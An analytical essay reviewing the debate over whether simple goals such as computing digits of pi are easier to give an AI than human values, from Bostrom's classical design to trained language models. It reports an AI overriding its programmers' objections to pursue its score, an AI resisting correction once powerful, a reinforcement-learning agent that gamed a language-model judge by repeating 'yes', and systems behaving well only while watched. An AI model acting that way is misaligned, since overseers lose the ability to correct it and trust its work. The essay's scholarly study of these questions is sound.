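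A defender of Loosemore answered that the AI needs only two goals, to understand English and to obey the instruction "be friendly". Nobody would have to code the meaning of "friendly", because the AI would learn it by learning English, and any useful AI has to learn language anyway. Bensinger disagreed, arguing that a general intelligence could be as ignorant of human language as an intelligent alien, and that a seed AI might become dangerous before it learned to talk. He added that understanding English might be no easier to code than values are. But his reply is much weaker if people build AIs that understand language well before they are dangerous.

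In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) made his own case against the "Canonical Logical AI", a design close to the classical one, which reasons with explicit statements about the world and maximizes an expected utility function. He claimed that the disaster stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine never doubts a conclusion it has reached. He argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. If its programmers told it that the dopamine drip must result from a design error, it couldn't consistently reply that it doesn't care.

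The expected-utility agent does not need this doctrine to go ahead despite the programmers' protest. Suppose the drip gives each person 10 points by the AI's measure if it works, ordinary help gives 6, and the AI is 99 percent sure the drip will work. The protest makes the AI doubt its reasoning and lowers its confidence to 70 percent. The drip's expected score is still 7, so the AI goes ahead. At 50 percent confidence, the expected score would be 5 and the AI would give up the drip, but because it doubted that the drip would produce the points, not because the programmers disliked the plan. An AI can know that it makes mistakes and still count as a mistake only what lowers its score.

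Loosemore's objection holds for a different machine, one that treats its written goal as fallible evidence of what its programmers want. For that machine, the protest is direct evidence that the drip is wrong. Such a machine is roughly Bostrom's value learner, and someone would have to build it that way. Loosemore instead predicted that the logical machine would notice its own contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. That would follow only if the contradiction existed.

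His argument about architecture was stronger. He proposed what he called swarm relaxation intelligence, in which behaviour comes from many simple elements adjusting to one another to satisfy many weak constraints. Such a system has no single statement of its goal that could ruin everything if slightly wrong. He counted zero logical AIs of human ability and about seven billion swarm intelligences, meaning people. The count is good evidence that a mind doesn't need an explicit utility function, but it doesn't show that an artificial swarm would be kind, since its constraints could favour anything. Still, if powerful AIs turn out to be swarms, programmers would have no line of code in which to write "digits of pi", and the pi machine would lose its main advantage.

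One commenter on Bensinger's post argued that a powerful AI must already care about many things, including true beliefs and workable plans, so caring about what humans mean should be no harder to add. The reply was that it is "relatively easy to get an AI to care about" something, but hard to get it to care about the right thing. This version of the ease claim doesn't mention simple goals. Bensinger's reason for it, given in the post, was that the world corrects bad reasoning by quickly exposing wrong predictions, but doesn't automatically correct wrong answers to moral dilemmas.

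### Petersen's argument that learning goals leads to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, accepted that nobody could code a complex goal but saw this as a reason for hope. Petersen argued that an AI would have to learn such a goal, and that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about what to want, which could lead the AI to ethics.

Petersen first had to explain how anyone can learn a final goal. An agent learns a subgoal by checking whether it serves some further goal, but a final goal doesn't serve a further one. If the agent corrects its final goal against a standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it changes the goal without a standard, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposed using coherence as the standard, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and wants fit together. People often start with a vague aim, such as a good life,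 and make it more definite by seeing which version fits with everything else they believe and want.

Petersen applied this to the paperclip maximizer. The AI has to work out for itself whether its goal covers staples, or clips in a simulated world, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. A coherent agent also cooperates with its own future versions, as a person does by booking an operation and then turning up for it. Software can copy and rewrite itself so easily that there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen added that there is no sharp line between the AI and its predecessors either, and these include its human designers. It should therefore interpret its goal in light of what they wanted, which was useful paperclips. Since the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the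 AI would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thought this might simply be ethical reasoning.

The step back to the designers is the weakest. An agent has a reason to help successors who will pursue its goal, but that gives it no reason to serve its predecessors. Natural selection produced human beings, but people who understand evolution don't feel obliged to have as many children as possible. An AI could also answer all the open questions about paperclips coherently by counting whatever is easiest to make as a paperclip.

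Petersen estimated about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. He listed five that he thought Bostrom already accepted and added the step about predecessors. If the six claims were independent and each had an 82 percent chance of being true, there would be about a 30 percent chance that all six were true.

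Petersen also admitted that his argument doesn't cover an AI whose goal is simple enough not to need learning. He suspected that no superintelligence could have such a goal, but allowed that programmers might tell a machine to make one exact kind of paperclip, specified by alloy, shape and size. In that case, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble." The claim that AIs with simple goals are easier to build therefore matters even more on Petersen's view than on Bostrom's, because Petersen's view implies that AIs with complex goals tend towards ethics and AIs with simple goals don't.

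### Happiness beside pi

Hedonism makes happiness easier to write down, though still harder than pi, but only by leaving out much of what people mean by happiness. A participant in the reading group's discussion thought that writing values down was almost the whole difficulty, and that a complete formal statement would be "99% of the way to machine code". That view fits the classical design, but a definition of happiness would also need to be connected to objects in the world, and the diamond maximizer lacks that connection.

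Happiness is easier to measure than to define, but the measure becomes unreliable when a powerful AI is scored on it. A government can ask people how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10 and learn something from the average. If a weak AI gets its score from this survey, it can raise the average from 6.5 to 7 only by improving people's lives. A powerful AI could raise it to 10 with drugs, threats or electrodes, because happiness can be measured only through people, and the AI can alter them. Calculating the digits of pi doesn't have this problem. A machine can tamper with its counter, but it can't change the digits, so anyone with an independent program can check its work.

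Once a goal is written in code, installing it in the classical design takes the same work whether the goal concerns happiness or pi. The timing problem gives pi an advantage when a seed AI can't yet represent happiness, because the AI can represent its own memory from the start. Motivational scaffolding relies on the same advantage, because it starts the AI on a simple goal when no better one is available.

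That advantage shrinks as the AI learns more. A machine that understands people well already has a far better concept of happiness than any programmer could write, and the remaining task is to make it act on that concept. Davis thought this step looked easy, but Bostrom expected the AI to be able to resist by then. Which of them is right depends on whether an AI comes to understand human concepts before it becomes too powerful to correct.

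## When goals are trained instead of programmed

Davis and Bostrom disagreed about whether a machine would understand human concepts before it became too powerful to correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have settled part of the question. By 2023 anyone could ask one whether a person with electrodes in their pleasure centres is really happy and get a sensible answer, although these systems were far from superintelligent. Their developers never wrote a definition of happiness into the program, which has no place for one.

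The ease claim comes from a literature about a different kind of machine, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. The goal is a separate part of the machine. Bostrom's 2003 essay recommended building AI this way, and his 2014 book analysed AIs as expected-utility agents. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would end up with a separate goal even if their first builders hadn't given them one.
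2. Programmers write the goal in code. Bostrom's comparison of two measuring programs assumes this, and Muehlhauser and Helm thought a goal had to be explicit to be safe. Hibbard expected the machine to learn its goal, and so, in 2001, did Yudkowsky.
3. Programmers have to finish the goal before the machine understands human concepts. Bensinger wrote this about seed AIs, and Bostrom's timing problem depends on it.
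4. The machine then pursues exactly what the programmers wrote. Bostrom's examples of paralysed faces and electrodes need this assumption.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Developers run the model on an enormous collection of text, and a training program repeatedly compares its prediction with the word that really follows and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After a huge number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant. The code that runs the finished model only does arithmetic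 with the weights and picks the next word. No line of that code specifies a goal such as being helpful or computing digits of pi. If the system has a goal, it lies somewhere in the weights, which nobody wrote and nobody can yet read the way one reads a program.

Programmers do write a rule into the training code, the error score, which is about as short as the rule for counting digits of pi. But the training program uses the score to adjust the weights, and the finished model doesn't use it. An agent that wanted a low error score would have a reason to seek out easily predicted text, such as a page of identical letters, and language models show no sign of doing that.

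Developers now describe the character they want in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of what it calls the constitution for its model Claude, a document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. The company introduced the basic method in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft based on a written principle, and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developers use those choices as a reward in further training. The principles contain words such as "harmful", which Muehlhauser and Helm thought programmers would have to define. The developers don't have to define these words, because the model has already learned a usable sense of them from training on text.

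Researchers have to test a model to find out which values it ended up with. *Value Drifts* (2025) treats a model's values as hidden positions behind its answers to questions that call for judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. If the model's answers support immigration with probability 0.7 on one question and 0.5 on another, its average support is 0.6, and a high average counts as a pro-immigration value. The researchers found that training on sample answers largely settles these positions, and that later training on preferences seldom changes them much. A measurement like this is what Armstrong called a descriptive utility function, so editing it would not change the system.

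### Whether the goal is still a separate part

In the classical design, putting a minus sign in front of the utility function makes an AI that produces paperclips avoid them instead. A trained language model has no explicit utility function to negate, but the reward used to train it can be negated. In work published in 2019, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward that researchers were using to train a language model. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. It still wrote fluent English even though its behaviour had reversed, much as one would expect from the classical design.

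Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models absorb human values from text together with knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and values can vary independently, doesn't apply to them. His argument relies on the frame problem, which is that an agent in the real world faces far more possibilities than it can examine. The agent therefore needs values to give it a sense of what is relevant before it can start.

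He imagines a shopper who compares products by 24 criteria, such as price, safety and beauty. If each criterion had ten levels, and the criteria interacted so much that a machine had to judge every combination separately, there would be 10²⁴ combinations. At a billion per second, the machine would need about 32 million years.

This argument is good against a machine that works everything out from scratch, but weaker against one that has learned what to pay attention to, because a system can learn what is relevant without learning to be kind. AlphaZero, for example, cannot examine every possible chess position, but it learned from its own games which moves deserve attention. A system that has learned what matters to people could also use that knowledge to deceive them.

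*Varieties of Doom* (JDP, 2025), a long essay on LessWrong, makes a more qualified case. It cites evidence that different networks form similar internal representations when trained on data about the same world. JDP takes this to undermine Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of alien minds, but concedes that it doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer, since systems with similar concepts could still have very different goals. A commenter reported that someone at OpenAI had said that repeating the same reinforcement learning with a different random start gives a model a slightly different personality. The reply was that reinforcement learning doesn't converge as reliably as training on a giant collection of text. If so, trained systems resemble one another more in their concepts than in their motives, and knowledge and motives are partly separable, although nobody can open a system and swap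 one set of motives for another.

Builders might also recreate the classical design from trained parts. JDP describes a strong language model that proposes and predicts, and a strong planner that searches the proposals for whatever scores best against a goal. Engineers would specify that goal separately, and he sees nothing to stop those at a large company from choosing a stupid one. The resulting machine could be a paperclip maximizer, and most of this literature's claims about simple goals would apply to it.

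### Who writes the goal now

Users can give a language model a goal by typing it. Heylighen argues that the model's goals come from these instructions and that it has no drive of its own. "Calculate digits of pi" and "help this man get over his wife's death" each take one sentence, so the simple goal is no longer easier to write as an instruction.

But a system told to calculate digits of pi does so because its training made it follow requests, and it will normally stop when asked, so the typed goal is not its final goal. To turn it into Bostrom's pi machine, developers would have to train away nearly everything else it learned from human writing. Armstrong faced the same difficulty with his charity worker, whose love of saving lives had to become a love of paperclips. His view that human goals are the easiest starting point looks better for trained systems than it did in 2013, although a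 system can act like a human without having human values.

One commenter on the exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel had already noticed this in 2012. Goertzel had predicted that the world would subvert a superintelligence's goal of calculating pi. The commenter called his argument "pretty much bulletproof-correct" for learning systems whose goals come from training alongside human culture, because such a system would also learn the human notion of a stupid goal. That is a fair description of today's language models. But the commenter went too far in claiming that the orthogonality thesis dissolves once someone specifies the kind of intelligence they mean. An AI can learn that people think a goal is stupid and pursue it anyway, and developers can keep training a system after it has absorbed human culture.

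### The dispute over what Bostrom expected

JDP's essay lists ideas he thinks later events refuted. He writes, "Contra Bostrom 2014", that before AIs become superintelligent, they will probably understand what people mean by the goals they set. As evidence that Bostrom thought otherwise, he quotes a passage in which an AI may understand that nobody meant for it to implant electrodes in people's brains, but its final goal is still to make people happy.

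Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the quotation seemed to support the opposite conclusion, and wondered whether JDP had made a typo. In the quotation, Bostrom accepts that the AI understands and denies only that it will act on what it understands.

JDP's argument was about timing. In Bostrom's story the superintelligence understands happiness, but the programmers had to write its goal earlier. If a weaker AI that people could still correct had contained a good representation of happiness, the programmers would have used it, and the goal would have been right. Bostrom expects the goal to be wrong by default, so JDP argued that Bostrom must have expected no usable representation of happiness to exist until an AI was superintelligent or otherwise beyond correction. JDP laid this out in 13 steps and supported it with Bostrom's passages on pleasure and happiness, where "code" plainly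 means an ordinary programming language. Habryka had guessed that 90 percent of readers would make no sense of the original paragraph. After further explanation, he said he could at least see the outline of an argument.

Another participant pointed out that Bostrom had called the problem value loading, not value understanding. Bostrom could have foreseen an AI that understood people early and still believed that nobody would know how to extract its concept of happiness and make that its goal. By this argument, early understanding doesn't contradict Bostrom unless training that AI also makes it care about the right things. JDP didn't claim that it would. He said he doesn't believe in alignment by default, and that the problem had gone from "basically literally impossible with current knowledge" to merely tricky.

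Habryka was right about the sentence JDP had quoted, and JDP was right that Bostrom's programmer has only a programming language to work with. But JDP went too far in concluding that Bostrom ruled out an AI having a usable concept before it became superintelligent. Motivational scaffolding, which Bostrom considered promising, requires the AI to have concepts good enough to express human values while programmers can still replace its goal. Bostrom thought a team would have to arrange this and might fail. Developers of language models get it without trying, because they first train the model to predict text and add the assistant's character afterwards. One participant compared the second step to a thin patch on top of the first.

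The assumption that an AI must be given its goal before it can understand it therefore fails for language models. The goal of calculating pi loses the advantage it had in a seed AI, because a language model already has a fair grasp of happiness when developers start shaping its character. Its concept of happiness is good enough for conversation, but it might fail if a powerful AI tried to maximize it.

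### What the older texts claimed

Matthew Barnett had started a similar argument two years earlier in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which asked whether Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should now think their problem easier, since OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant. The answer depended on what they had believed before. Barnett separated the task of specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones from the task of making an AI care about that function. He accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but claimed they had thought both tasks were hard, not just the second.

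Some of his evidence came from a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares also drew the learned objective and the process that maximizes it as two pieces that somebody has to connect, which is the classical design with a learned goal instead of a programmed one.

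Barnett also quoted a MIRI research agenda that called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine could read, even for simple tasks. The agenda concluded that an agent would have to learn those intentions from data, as programs learn to recognize cats. Most of these writers, then, had given up on programmers writing human values by hand, and they still regarded getting the function by any other means as a large, unsolved problem.

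The best evidence on timing is Bensinger's concession that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky commented that controlling Earth's destiny was probably "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believes this would not expect a useful period in which an AI understands people but can't yet overpower them.

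Soares remembered the history differently. He recalled people saying that of course an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and looking at some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about the Outcome Pump, which a later reviewer of Barnett's post read as an implausible denial that the essay had been a parable about AI. After a year, Barnett admitted that his wording had been careless and had predictably misled people.

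The quotations support Barnett on the narrow historical question. They show that MIRI's researchers expected difficulty both in stating what people want and in getting a machine to want it. Barnett said he was not making the stronger claim that they thought an AI would never understand human values, and the quotations don't support that claim.

### Whether a machine pursues what its makers wrote

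Bostrom's programmer needed definitions of `people` and `happiness` to write a utility function. Barnett suggested that developers could soon just ask a language model how good an outcome is. In code, his idea might look like this:

```
def U(outcome):
    return ask(model, "How good is this outcome, from 0 to 10?", outcome)
```

This is shorter than the program that counts digits of pi. A complete description would have to include the model's billions of weights, so human values haven't become simple. But description length no longer measures how much work the programmers have to do, because training produces the weights.

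Barnett expected such a function to become about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. Whether that is good enough depends on how hard a planner searches for outcomes that score well. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is disastrous but the model scores it 10, while the best good plan scores 9. Someone who asks about three plans has a 0.03 percent chance of hitting one of these disastrous plans. A planner that scores 100,000 plans has about a 99.995 percent chance of finding at least one, and it will then choose one because nothing scores higher. A program that compares a file with the digits of pi makes no such mistakes, however many files the planner tries. The pi goal therefore keeps its advantage, which grows as the planner becomes more powerful.

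JDP's summary of Yudkowsky's argument for the paperclip maximizer includes the same point in general terms, that a deeper search overfits to incidental features of the goal. JDP had seen a small version of this himself while training an agent by reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge. The agent learned to fill its output with the word "yes", which got the judge to answer yes to any question. At first the agent only sometimes repeated the word, but the reward strengthened the habit. JDP found that catching such habits early could stop the clever version from developing, but he called this only "a baby gate" against a capable planner. He wanted useful work, and nobody had written a goal about the word "yes", but the training produced this much simpler behavior, as Yudkowsky had feared would happen with smiles.

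In his restatement a year later, Barnett described what he thought was a common belief around 2015, that developers would give an AI a specific goal and the AI would follow it to the letter, with disastrous results. Current language models typically follow an instruction in the sense the user intended. This is good evidence about how they treat instructions, but weaker evidence about what happens when developers reward a system millions of times for a score that only approximates what they want. The developers do specify the score exactly, but the system may come to pursue the score itself, a trick that raises it, or some habit that happened to accompany high scores.

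### Careless builders and the cleaning robot

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, questioned the older arguments in a podcast interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He doubted that developers could first make a system very capable and leave its goals for later. In his example, a house-cleaning robot rewarded for removing dust may throw out valuable but dusty objects, or rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. To make it a good cleaner, its developers have to teach it a lot about what people want from a clean house, so improving its skill and improving its aims are largely the same work.

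Bostrom's forecast depends on a team that wants an impressive AI quickly and doesn't much care about its goal. In Garfinkel's example, that team ends up with a robot nobody wants. Garfinkel was also sceptical of what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one system jumps from modest to overwhelming ability in a world that has otherwise hardly changed. If progress is smoother, developers will see many weaker systems misbehave first and have time to respond.

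Garfinkel's argument is strongest where bad goals lead to visibly bad work. It doesn't apply to systems that behave well only while people are checking, or to tasks that require little understanding of what people want. A theorem prover, for example, can be excellent at its job without valuing human life.

Developers have a practical reason to concentrate on work that a program can check. A program can easily check a million proofs or pieces of code, while a person who took 30 seconds to judge each of a million conversations would need about 8,300 hours, or some four years of full-time work. Language models can do some of the judging, but a system may learn to fool them, as JDP's agent did. JDP summarizes Yudkowsky's argument, updated for current methods, as the claim that a powerful planner trained mostly on mathematics and science, where answers are easy to verify, will by default be intelligent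 and unkind. JDP doubts that the first very capable AIs will turn out this way, and he recommends starting an agent's training on tasks with verifiable rewards so that it learns not to cheat itself. Bostrom had written that a simple goal is easier for an AI to learn, without giving a separate reason. The difficulty of judging conversations is a reason, but it shows only that feedback is easier to get on work a program can check, and a system rewarded for correct proofs need not end up with the goal of producing proofs.

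### The position of Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares no longer picture programmers writing an AI's goal. They describe AI as something people grow. They say engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the mind it produces, so nobody can choose what it will want. They expect a mature AI to have complicated preferences that are nearly impossible to predict and almost certainly not what its trainers intended. In *Losing the Future*, on the book's website, they write that they know of no reason to think the procedure is even likely to produce beings that are conscious and want a future full of consciousness, though they don't predict this with certainty.

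The MIRI agenda that Barnett quoted contains an older form of the argument. People do not come to abhor contraceptives when they learn that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children. An AI could likewise understand its training without adopting its trainers' purposes.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company trying to build a paperclip maker is nearly as unlikely to succeed as one trying to build a kind AI. Soares had already written that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any goal, as opposed to choosing the goal. In a caricature of MIRI's view that he admitted might be unfair, Barnett put the pointing at 99 percent of the problem and the choice of the right values at 1 percent. With those figures, the claim that simple goals are easier would still be true but would matter little, because an AI with human values would take only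 about 1 percent more work.

Their forecast of disaster therefore can't rest on the claim that simple goals are easier to build. Bostrom describes a careless team that picks a simple goal because it is easy to code, while they describe a careful team that gets a strange and complicated goal because it can't control what training produces. They need to compare the few goals that would be good for people with the many that training might produce. They also have to show that training on human text and human ratings doesn't push strongly enough towards the few. The models' usual good behaviour is evidence against this argument, and cases like the agent that printed "yes" are evidence for it.

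JDP puts the chance of the classic paperclip outcome, with nothing of value left, below 1 percent. He got a much smaller figure, about 4 in 10 million, by multiplying the chances that future AIs would lack each of six features, including consciousness, care for one another and boredom. He advised readers not to take such numbers literally. One commenter noted that multiplying the chances is valid only if the features are independent. Another objected that an AI could be self-aware, cooperate with its copies, avoid getting stuck in loops and keep learning, and still be a paperclip maximizer. This objection is more serious, because a machine that got bored with one way of making paperclips could simply look for another.
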